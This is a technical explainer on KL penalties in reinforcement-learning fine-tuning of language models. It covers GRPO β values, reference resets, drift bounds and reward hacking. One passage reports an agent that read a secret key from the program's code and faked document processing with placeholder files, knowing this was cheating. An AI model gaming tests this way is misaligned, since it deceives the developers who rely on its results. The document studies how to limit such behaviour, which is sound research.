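The model trained with the uniform penalty produced the best images by HPSv3 but learned the task more slowly. *GARDO* learned as fast as GRPO without a penalty and lost much less image quality, although it still ended below the starting model. On a second task, rendering legible text, the score it was trained to raise went from 0.92 to 0.96 between steps 600 and 1,400, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The method therefore seems to slow reward hacking considerably without stopping it. These results don't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of the resets.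 The selective penalty also misses exploits that get undeservedly high scores from the other two reward models as well.

### Comparing published values

Published values of β differ by up to a factor of 400. The lowest in the table below comes from NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report on a long training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports a search in which human raters gave poor scores to models trained with β at 0 and at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

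| Run | β | Source of the reward | KL term | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Reward model | In the loss, per token | Fixed |
| InstructGPT | 0.01–0.02 | Reward model | In the reward, per token | Fixed |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.010–0.018 | Answer checker | In the loss, per token | Fixed |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 0.001 | Rules | In the loss, written for whole responses | Replaced every 400 steps |
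| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Rules and tests | In the loss, written for whole responses | Replaced after setbacks |

DeepSeekMath's KL coefficient was 40 times R1-Zero's, but that does not mean it restrained drift 40 times as strongly. The same coefficient can restrain drift by very different amounts in different training runs, for three reasons.

The strength of a given β depends first on the scale of the reward. If rewards run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 and the code does not normalise them, the same β is a hundred times weaker relative to the reward. GRPO removes this problem by dividing by the standard deviation, but this makes the penalty's effective strength depend on each prompt's success rate.

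Averaging the divergence over tokens can make a larger difference. For the earlier 1,000-token response with a divergence of 10 nats, a β of 0.04 lowers the reward by 0.4 points if the code subtracts the total penalty, but by only 0.0004 if it subtracts the average per token.

The effect of a given penalty coefficient also depends on how the estimator is applied. *DeepSeek-R1* writes k3 with the probabilities of whole responses, while *DeepSeekMath* applies it to single tokens. Taken literally, the whole-response formula gives nearly every response the same weight in the gradient once typical responses have diverged by several nats, and equally weighted contributions cancel out on average. Code that applies k3 token by token still distinguishes tokens whose probabilities have changed from those whose probabilities have not.

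It is therefore better to compare runs by the drift they reached, in nats per response, than by β. But some values of β are so small that the details hardly matter. By the break-even formula for the true reverse KL, a β of 0.001 would stop only an exploit rarer than 1 in 10⁴³⁴, which no model would sample. At that strength the penalty can slow the spread of an exploit, but it can't keep the exploit from eventually dominating the model's responses.

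### Replacing the reference during training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. It replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about every 205,000 responses. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against training stability.

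Under this loose restraint, R1-Zero mixed languages within a single response, which made its text hard to read. For the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek kept the same β and replacement schedule but added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss of performance. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps at a lower sampling temperature (0.7 instead of 1) and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

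The DeepSeekMath project had already tried replacing the reference model in iterative GRPO, a version of the method. Each round starts by setting the reference to the current policy. The project also kept retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10% older data. This retraining justifies moving the reference, because the reward model has then learned from text like the newer policy's. If a developer moves the reference without retraining the reward model, the policy can start producing text unlike the text the reward model was trained on.

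In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run but kept the original reference model. The new labels helped even though the reference was never reset. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time over those from a run whose reward model had been trained only on the original model's samples.

### The evidence from ProRL

ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, 2025) periodically copies a recent policy into the reference model and clears the optimiser's state, including AdamW's running averages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that without these resets, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective.

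*Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA trained a small reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours, in eight consecutive runs. When the researchers extended the first run, the model's validation score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They then reset the reference model and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, and the validation scores improved again. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

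The recovery in the second run is the best evidence that resets help, since nothing else changed at that point, but it doesn't show which of the two resets helped. Later runs also changed the training data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the length limit, so they provide little evidence about resets.

It is also doubtful that the KL term was holding the model back. With β at 0.0001 and k3 in the loss, the penalty's push against a token that has become more likely is at most 0.0001, while advantages are typically around 1. Its pull on a token that has become rarer reaches 1 only when the token is about 10,000 times rarer than under the reference. GRPO's advantages cancel out within each group and leave the reward part of the loss near zero, so the KL term can easily dominate the logged loss without dominating the gradient. Clearing the optimiser's state may have contributed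 more to the recovery than changing the reference.

Long training does not require resets either. *JustRL* (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 4,000 steps in a single stage with fixed settings. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28% to 58%, without the collapses or plateaus that prompt developers to intervene.

### How small steps add up

When the reference model is reset between stages, the KL penalty limits drift within each stage but not over the whole run. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β), and the next starts from the result. If the rewards don't change, 26 stages at the same β therefore lead to the same policy as a single stage at β/26.

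R1-Zero's schedule divides its 10,400 steps into 26 stages. Take a behaviour that starts at odds of 1 in 10 million, and suppose that the reward is just large enough to double its odds in each stage. With a fixed reference, the odds would double once and stay at 1 in 5 million. With resets, they grow by a factor of 2²⁶, or 67 million, to 6.7 to 1:

| After stage | Share of responses | KL from that stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
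| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.00002 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.017 | 1.2 |
| 23 | 46% | 0.057 | 6.7 |
| 26 | 87% | 0.032 | 13.6 |

The third column gives the KL that a training run normally logs, and it never exceeds 0.06 nats, even as the behaviour becomes dominant.

The example is not a forecast for R1-Zero, because at those odds the behaviour would have only about a 2% chance of appearing among the first stage's 205,000 responses. Its odds could therefore double only as a side effect of training on related responses. An exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 would appear about 20 times in the first stage, so training could reinforce it directly. Its odds would need to double only 14 times for it to make up more than half of all responses.

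Resets can also make an exploit harder to remove. If cheating is common when the developer replaces the reference, the penalty then pulls the policy back towards cheating. The danger is greatest when a jump in KL triggers the reset, as in *GARDO* and sometimes in *Scaling Up RL*, because a newly found exploit can cause such a jump. A controller responds to the same jump by raising β. Before a reset, it makes sense to read a sample of the policy's responses and, if they look wrong, return to a checkpoint from before the jump.

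A developer can keep a frozen copy of the original model and log the KL from it as well, at the cost of running one more model on some of the responses. *SIFR* (2026), a method for models that generate data by gradually transforming noise, turns such a copy into an optional second constraint. Its main reference is a moving average of the policy's recent weights, which follows the policy continuously instead of in jumps. The frozen model can have its own drift budget and its own penalty strength. This allows the policy to move steadily while limiting how far it gets in total. (Some researchers use resets for a different purpose, to steer training towards flatter optima.)

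### Reading the curves

Three curves give the first hints that the penalty is badly set: the reward, the KL from the reference and the length of responses.

| Penalty | Reward | KL from the reference | Response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too strong | Levels off early | Levels off at a low value | Hardly changes, or shrinks if the code charges for total KL |
| Too weak | Keeps rising while held-out scores stall or fall | Climbs without levelling off, or jumps | May grow or shrink suddenly |
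| Acting alone | Flat, often at its minimum or maximum | Falls as the policy returns to the reference, or jumps if training becomes unstable | Moves back towards the reference's, or becomes erratic |

None of these signs is conclusive. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained without any penalty. The KL rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs, and Lambert calls this a healthy shape. A change in length can also have other causes. In the third run of *Scaling Up RL*, responses suddenly became longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. The researchers left β unchanged and penalised responses that did not end properly.

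The penalty acts alone when all responses in a group earn the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that this happened in 54% of steps early in training and 62% late in training, in a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy can look stable while the model learns nothing from the updates. The standard deviation of the advantages is a direct sign of the problem, because it falls to zero.

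If every answer gets the same reward in only some groups, the other groups still supply a reward signal. The danger arises when this happens in nearly all groups for a long stretch of training. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a summary of a textbook chapter with its own training runs, warns that the KL term can contribute to a collapse when rewards vanish and the penalty becomes the main source of the gradient. A penalty that dominates training can also make the model's outputs too random.

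A penalty with a tiny β can do this, probably because AdamW rescales the gradient. Once the reward has contributed nothing for long enough, AdamW's running average of squared gradients shrinks, and the small KL gradient produces updates of normal size. Lowering β further then makes little difference. If the average reward is at its maximum, the developer can stop the run. If it is at zero, the developer needs easier prompts or a reward that gives partial credit.

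Some failures look like a badly set β but have another cause. *Where to Look* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to move through a scene to a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before this training, 15.0% after training with β at 0.05, and 9.4% with β at 0.01. The drop was smaller with the stronger penalty only because the penalty let training change the model less. When a model gets worse at every β tested, and the drop shrinks as β grows, the developer should look for the fault in the reward or the training set-up.

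## Deciding whether to train without the penalty

Many developers set β to 0, which removes the KL term and the reference model from training. This gives up little protection against reward hacking compared with the smallest published values of β, since a β of 0.001 stops only exploits so rare that no model would sample them. Removing the penalty also saves memory and computing time and may lead to a higher reward. However, the model may lose skills it had before, or training may collapse.

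### The cost of a second model

The reference model needs no gradients or optimiser state, but its weights must stay in memory. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a 1-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A copy of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026) would fill 70. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the copy takes 14 gigabytes. The reference takes no extra memory if training changes only a small adapter added to frozen weights, because switching the adapter off recovers the reference model.

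The reference model must also process every response. Generating a response takes roughly as much arithmetic as one forward pass, and training on it takes roughly as much as three, because the backward pass takes about twice the work of a forward pass. The reference model adds one more forward pass, which raises the total by about 25%. Running time grows by less, because the reference model processes all of a response's tokens in parallel, while generation produces them one at a time. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to do tasks in a computer terminal, and typically used six GPU nodes for generation and only two for training.

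The reference model takes the same amount of memory and compute at any nonzero β, whether 0.0001 or 0.04.

### Reasons in the published recipes

*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty as unnecessary for training a model to reason at length, because such a model moves far from its starting point anyway. The penalty suits training on human preferences, where developers want to adjust the model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model. To avoid the hacking of reward models, DAPO gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Its developers also rewrote the mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes parsing errors less likely.

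DAPO, which omits the KL penalty, reached 50% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 30% for plain GRPO. The paper's breakdown attributes the 20-point gain to five other changes, mainly to sampling, clipping and the treatment of overlong responses, and does not list the effect of removing the penalty. DAPO therefore shows that a run can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. Later recipes have still dropped it, including *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, which cites DAPO as precedent.

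Other developers give related reasons. The Dr. GRPO paper argues that the penalty was meant to keep the policy close to the text the reward model was trained to judge, and that a rule-based checker needs no such limit because it isn't trained. Mistral's 2025 report on its Magistral models says that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, so a second model was not worth the extra computation. The Allen Institute for AI left the penalty out of Olmo 3 to allow freer updates, and reported neither over-optimisation nor instability as a result. The Chinese company Z.ai omitted it from GLM-4.5, and Lambert reports that GLM-5 also omits it "to accelerate RL improvement".

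Lambert says that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the objective of Kimi K1.5 and K2 as having a regularisation parameter. These accounts can both be correct if the regularisation keeps the policy near a recent copy of itself. The theory paper's analysis suggests that it does, because the objective favours policies close to the current one. This works like resetting the reference in every round, so it does not limit the total drift.

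A training recipe can also specify a reference model without using it. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), which trains an agent to direct video generators, defines a fixed reference policy but sets the KL coefficient to 0. Readers have to check the coefficient to know whether the penalty affected training.

### How far to trust the checker

The Dr. GRPO argument is sound but incomplete. A program that compares two integers works equally well on any text, but a checker can have loopholes from the start, and a policy trained without the penalty has more opportunity to find them.

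Ivison and colleagues later had a language model audit the 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated for training. It flagged 76% for tests too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the task, and another 11% for leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It labelled only 8% as free of problems, and the team repaired or discarded the rest. The labels come from a single model and may be too harsh, but they suggest that a verifiable reward can still be easy to exploit.

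A light check of a 9-billion-parameter model trained without the KL penalty (β = 0) found two clear cases of reward hacking on a public benchmark. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the program's own code. It called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored 0 on the benchmark's tests. There was no matching run with a penalty, so nobody can tell whether the penalty would have made a difference.

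### Exploration at a few decisive tokens

A small experiment gives some direct support to the argument that the penalty hampers exploration. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to extend this skill to slightly longer numbers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

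The model got most of the written steps right on longer numbers. It failed mainly at a few "critical tokens", where it had to copy out a number longer than any it had seen and tended to treat it as shorter. It never recovered from an error at one of these tokens, and it was noticeably less certain there. The policy therefore needs to depart from the reference only at these few tokens, but the usual KL penalty applies the same β at every token.

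Despite their title, Vassoyan and colleagues kept the penalty and changed its weight. They multiplied each token's penalty by

[ (H_max − H) / H_max ]^m

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability), H_max is the largest possible entropy, and m is a setting. Suppose there are 16 possible characters and the reference divides its probability evenly between two. The fraction is then 0.75, and with m at 10 the penalty falls to 6% of its normal strength. Where the reference is nearly certain, the penalty keeps almost all its strength.

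The weighted penalty clearly beat the standard one when a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits learned to add eight-digit numbers. The probability of the correct critical token rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, while under the standard one it repeatedly rose and then fell back to its initial level. The experiment covers one tiny model and one artificial task. It also compares only the two penalties, so it does not show how either would perform against no penalty.

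The weighting is attractive for limiting reward hacking because the full penalty still applies when the reference model gives almost no probability to the token that begins an exploit. The full penalty also applies to a correct token that the reference gives almost no probability, a drawback that Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. An exploit that the reference rates about as likely as an honest attempt would incur almost no penalty.

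### Why the policy may stay close anyway

Without the penalty, the objective no longer includes the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can allow catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while it learns a new task. The reward-tilted formula for the best policy also no longer applies. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents with no KL term, notes this about its own objective. Every policy that always earns the top reward is equally good under this objective, and only the starting point and the updates determine which one training reaches.

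Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some models using GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

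A model can avoid forgetting by learning little, so a fair comparison has to match models on how well they learned the new skill. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could achieve. As the new skill improved, performance on the old tasks hardly changed with GRPO but dropped with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a large loss on the old tasks.

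To find out what determines the loss, they built a toy task small enough to train to completion many times. A simple network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on saying whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Many different output distributions were therefore perfect solutions. The researchers measured how much the network forgot about clothing and fitted a curve to predict this from various measures of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

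| Measure of change | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the weights, by three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations, by two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Models trained by either method fell on the same curve, so at a given KL they forgot equally. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes as if it were a general result comes from the toy task. For the language models R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating the KL and the accuracy. The relationship is still useful, particularly because a developer can measure the KL on the training prompts without knowing which old skills are at risk.

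Two further tests suggest that the final distribution matters more than the method that produced it. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate which perfectly accurate labelling was closest to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other test, a model trained to imitate the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off.

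### The role of the policy's own samples

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain its smaller drift: it trains on the policy's own responses, and it learns from wrong responses as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the responses | Right and wrong responses | Right responses only |
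| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy itself | GRPO | REINFORCE with advantages of 1 and 0 |
| Elsewhere | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

The two methods that used the policy's own samples behaved alike, and both forgot less and drifted less than the other two at the same level of new skill. Learning from wrong responses made little difference. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less but attributed this to the wrong responses. The ablation covers only one task and one small model, so it doesn't fully settle the disagreement.

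*Retaining by Doing*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Razin, Narasimhan and Chen, supports the same explanation. It found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning in both Llama and Qwen models, and traced the difference to training on the policy's own samples, not to the KL penalty. Lambert explains why this training can preserve old behaviour even though the reverse KL is mode-seeking. A language model's distribution has many peaks, so training on its own samples can move the peak for the new task and leave the others where they are. The reverse KL might be expected to discard old behaviour only if the distribution had a single peak. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text it would rarely generate, which can distort the other peaks as well.

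Memorising another author's solution can move a model much further from its original policy than learning to succeed requires. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the nearest policy that always succeeds is the original one with the failures removed, and its reverse KL from the original is ln(1/p). That is 0.7 nats when p is 50% and 4.6 nats when it is 1%. If the model instead memorises one 200-token solution by another author, to which it originally gave an average probability of 50% per token, the KL is 200 × ln 2, or 139 nats.

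Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to this nearest policy when rewards are 0 or 1, but they assume that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common correct solution displaces the others, so the policy ends up further away than the nearest one. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a tendency.

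This tendency protects old skills but does not protect against exploits. On the hard coding problem from earlier, a policy that always cheats is 6.9 nats from the reference, while one that always solves the problem honestly is 13.8 nats away. The nearest successful policy is a cheating one, so a preference for small changes makes cheating more likely.

None of the GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* used a KL penalty, so the paper doesn't show whether one would reduce forgetting further. If forward KL is the best predictor of forgetting, GRPO's published penalty may suit this purpose better than a corrected one, because its gradient for each token is that of the forward KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open whether the relationship between forward KL and forgetting holds for the largest models, and whether it holds when the samples come from an older version of the policy. The second question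 matters for agents, which are usually trained on samples that are several updates old.

### Collapse in agent training

Ivison and colleagues allowed samples to be up to four steps old. Their agents could make up to 64 tool calls per task and write up to 65,536 tokens. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The instability grew once an agent took more than 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns.

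Part of the trouble was that one program generated the responses and another computed the updates. Even with identical weights, rounding errors made the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision greatly reduced the largest of these differences in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Using groups of 32 responses instead of 8 also helped.

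Ivison and colleagues also tried a small KL penalty. It made the collapses less severe but led to a lower reward overall than training without it, so the final recipe sets β to 0. They mention this only in passing and give no figures, so it is unclear how much the penalty lowered the reward or whether a smaller β would have been a better compromise. Still, the result makes sense, because pulling the policy towards the starting model helps it recover when training goes wrong but also limits useful learning.

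The final recipe did not seem to damage related skills. The 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems with access to the terminal. The team had not trained it on either benchmark. But both test the kind of careful problem-solving that the training exercised, so the gains are little evidence of how the recipe affects more distant abilities such as conversation.

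### Limiting the gap to the sampling policy

Instead of the penalty, Ivison and colleagues used Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2026. DPPO replaces PPO's clipping. It compares the probability that the generating program gave each token with the probability that the policy in training gives it now, and drops the token from the update if the two differ by more than a threshold, here 0.1. This difference is the total variation distance with the vocabulary reduced to two options, the sampled token and everything else.

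PPO's clipping depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it treats rare and common tokens very differently from DPPO:

| Probability when sampled → now | Ratio | Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | DPPO with threshold 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 → 0.010 | 10 | Stops the push | Allows it (difference 0.009) |
| 0.50 → 0.58 | 1.16 | Allows it | Allows it (difference 0.08) |
| 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.87 | Allows it | Stops the push (difference 0.12) |

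The ratio is a poor guide for rare tokens, because a tiny rounding error can change it greatly while hardly affecting the policy's behaviour. Lambert describes two other methods with the same purpose. The GLM-5 recipe uses IcePop and Kimi's uses an interval on the log-ratio, and both discard the gradient from tokens on which the sampling and training policies differ too much. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, training with DPPO collapsed less than training with GRPO.

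Lambert presents these methods as the new direction of regularisation, now that drift from the sampler causes more failures than drift from the starting model. Like clipping, they limit the change within each batch but not the total drift from the starting model. If a token that begins an exploit has a probability of 0.001, DPPO's threshold allows that probability to rise by up to 0.1 per batch, so the token can become almost certain within ten batches. Clipping at 1.2 would allow the same rise in 38 batches. Real updates are usually much smaller than either limit, but neither limit would prevent the total rise. DPPO lets a rare token's probability rise more in a single batch than clipping does, whether the token begins an exploit or a new way of solving the problem.

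### When to keep the penalty and when to drop it

The choice depends on what the developer fears most and on how much the model has to change:

| Feature of the run | Favours keeping the penalty | Favours dropping it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | A reward model that is accurate only on text like the reference's | A checker that has passed an audit |
| Known exploits | Much rarer than honest solutions in the reference, and hardly better rewarded | None found, or so common in the reference that no useful β would stop them |
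| Starting model | A finished assistant whose other skills and style must survive | A base model that has yet to learn most of the desired behaviour |
| Change required | Small, because the model already succeeds fairly often | Large, as in learning to reason at length |
| Stability | Old samples and no other safeguard | Fresh samples, or a limit such as DPPO's |
| Cost | A small model, or an adapter on frozen weights | A model so large that a second copy takes dozens of GPUs |

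A developer who mainly fears forgetting can do two short runs, one with a small penalty and one without, to see whether the penalty preserves skills outside the training task and how much it lowers the reward.

A developer who drops the penalty can still log the KL from the original model with little extra compute, by loading that model from disk every hundred steps or so and running it over a few hundred saved responses.

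## Working out what a limit on drift can guarantee

A small KL divergence from the reference model guarantees that no behavior that was very rare under the reference has become common under the policy. This is true for any reward and any training method, whether the developer limits the KL with a penalty or only logs it. But "small" here means a fraction of a nat for a whole response.

### How common a rare event can become

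Take any event, such as "the program cheats the tests", with probability q under the reference and p under the policy. The cheapest way to get from q to p is to multiply the probability of every response in the event by p/q, and that of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Moving probability around within either set only adds to the divergence. The reverse KL, K, therefore satisfies

K ≥ p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

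If the event has a reference probability of one in a million, raising it to 1.2% costs about 0.112 − 0.012 = 0.1 nats. A policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can't cheat more often than that. The table gives the highest probability an event can reach for three budgets:

| Probability under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
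| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

At 13.8 nats, which is ln(1,000,000), the limit on the one-in-a-million event disappears.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a simpler bound, under which p and q differ by at most √(K/2). This is much looser for rare events. It allows a difference of 22 percentage points when K is 0.1 nats and rules nothing out when K is 10. They also show that when rewards are 0 or 1, β limits K under exact gradient ascent from the reference. The penalised objective never falls below its starting value, and the reward can rise by at most 1 minus the initial pass rate, so K can't exceed (1 − initial pass rate)/β. If the model almost always fails at the start, a β of 0.04 guarantees only that K stays below 25 nats. Guaranteeing that K stays below 0.1 nats would take a β of about 10.

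The KL budget applies to the whole response, but training code often logs the average per token. At 0.001 nats per token, a 100-token response has a KL of 0.1 nats and a 10,000-token response has 10, so the limit on the probability of the one-in-a-million event rises from 1.2% to 76%. At R1-Zero's initial maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the KL would be 33 nats and the event's probability would no longer be limited. The studies discussed here report whole-response KL for short texts. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats over 24 tokens, and an experiment described below allowed 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens. Even a tenth of the lowest per-token rate in these studies would add up to 39 nats over 10,000 tokens. Most of that drift could be harmless changes of wording, but we can't tell from the KL alone.

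A logged KL is usually also an average over prompts. With an average of 0.1 nats, the policy can use an exploit every time on 0.7% of prompts, even if the reference model would use it only once in a million samples, as long as the policy matches the reference on all other prompts.

### Distance without direction

The bound limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that, with 0/1 rewards, a method that uses only the training record can't guarantee to reduce exploits without also reducing correct responses. Suppose the responses that pass a checker fall into two sets, A and B. In one case, A contains the correct responses and B the exploits, and in the other case the sets are swapped. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the training record, including the samples, gradients and KL values, is also the same. An update that makes B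 rarer without making A rarer would therefore reduce exploits in the first case but correct responses in the second. This result applies to the KL penalty because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference model.

The proof requires a guarantee that holds whichever set is correct, but developers usually know something about which one is. If they trained the reference on good human solutions, the set it favours is probably the correct one. Checking some of the passing responses by hand also helps, because it rules out possibilities that contradict the results.

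### How much reward a KL budget can buy

For the reward-tilted optimum, the gain in reward has an exact formula. The logarithm of π*/π_ref is r/β − log Z. Its average over the optimum's samples is the reverse KL, and its average over the reference's samples is minus the forward KL. Subtracting one from the other removes log Z and leaves

gain in average reward = β × (reverse KL + forward KL)

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives this and shows how to estimate the best possible gain at each KL from the reference model's samples alone. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best gain at a KL of K is σ√(2K), which is 0.45 standard deviations at 0.1 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that a similar square-root limit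 holds, whatever the algorithm, whenever the tails of the reward are as light as a normal distribution's.

GRPO falls short of the maximum reward gain possible at a given KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with PPO and with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL, while GRPO and PPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. Much of GRPO's drift therefore does not increase the reward, and at a given KL it probably exploits a flawed reward less than the worst case allows, a margin that a better optimiser would lose.

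The same work shows that an error in the proxy reward affects the optimum through the factor exp(error/β). The same factor favoured the better-rewarded cheating programs on the easy coding problem. If large errors are common enough, even a very strict KL limit fails to contain their effect.

### Large errors and tiny divergences

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Its main theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For such rewards, given any proxy gain, however large, and any KL, however small, some policy achieves that gain within that KL.

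A Pareto distribution with index 2 shows how. The probability that a response scores above x is 1/x², so one response in a million scores above 1,000. Suppose the policy moves 1% of its probability to such responses. Counting each of them as only 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 10. By the formula for rare events, the move costs 0.08 nats. Choosing rarer responses makes the same gain cheaper:

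| Score of the chosen responses | Probability under the reference | Share under the policy | Proxy gain | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | about 10 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | about 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | about 10 | 0.00015 |

If the true reward runs from 0 to 1, the average true reward of the policy in the top row can change by at most 0.01, because 99% of its responses are the same as before. Its proxy reward, however, has increased a lot.

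Light tails prevent this. The gain then has a limit at every KL and shrinks to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high. This is because exp((true + error)/β) splits into exp(true/β) × exp(error/β), so under independence the optimal policy shifts towards high true reward exactly as much as it would without error. Some of the KL budget is used to raise the error, but this does no harm.

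The theorem shows that bad policies exist at low KL, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty is more likely to end with both a high reward and a high KL. They are more worried about controllers that hold the KL at a target, since making rare exploits more extreme can then raise the proxy reward while the KL stays the same. GRPO faces two further obstacles to finding such policies. With 64 responses per group, a one-in-a-million response appears about once in 16,000 groups. When it does appear, dividing by the standard deviation limits its advantage to at most 7.94, whether it scored 1,000 or a million. This removes the extra incentive for extreme scores, though training would still make such a response more common.

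#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

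Random sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that giving it 1% of the probability would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. In the Pareto example, 0.08 nats was enough for a gain of 10.

This is fairly good evidence that these two models don't have the problem. It is weaker evidence about other reward models, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

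#### Errors that depend on quality

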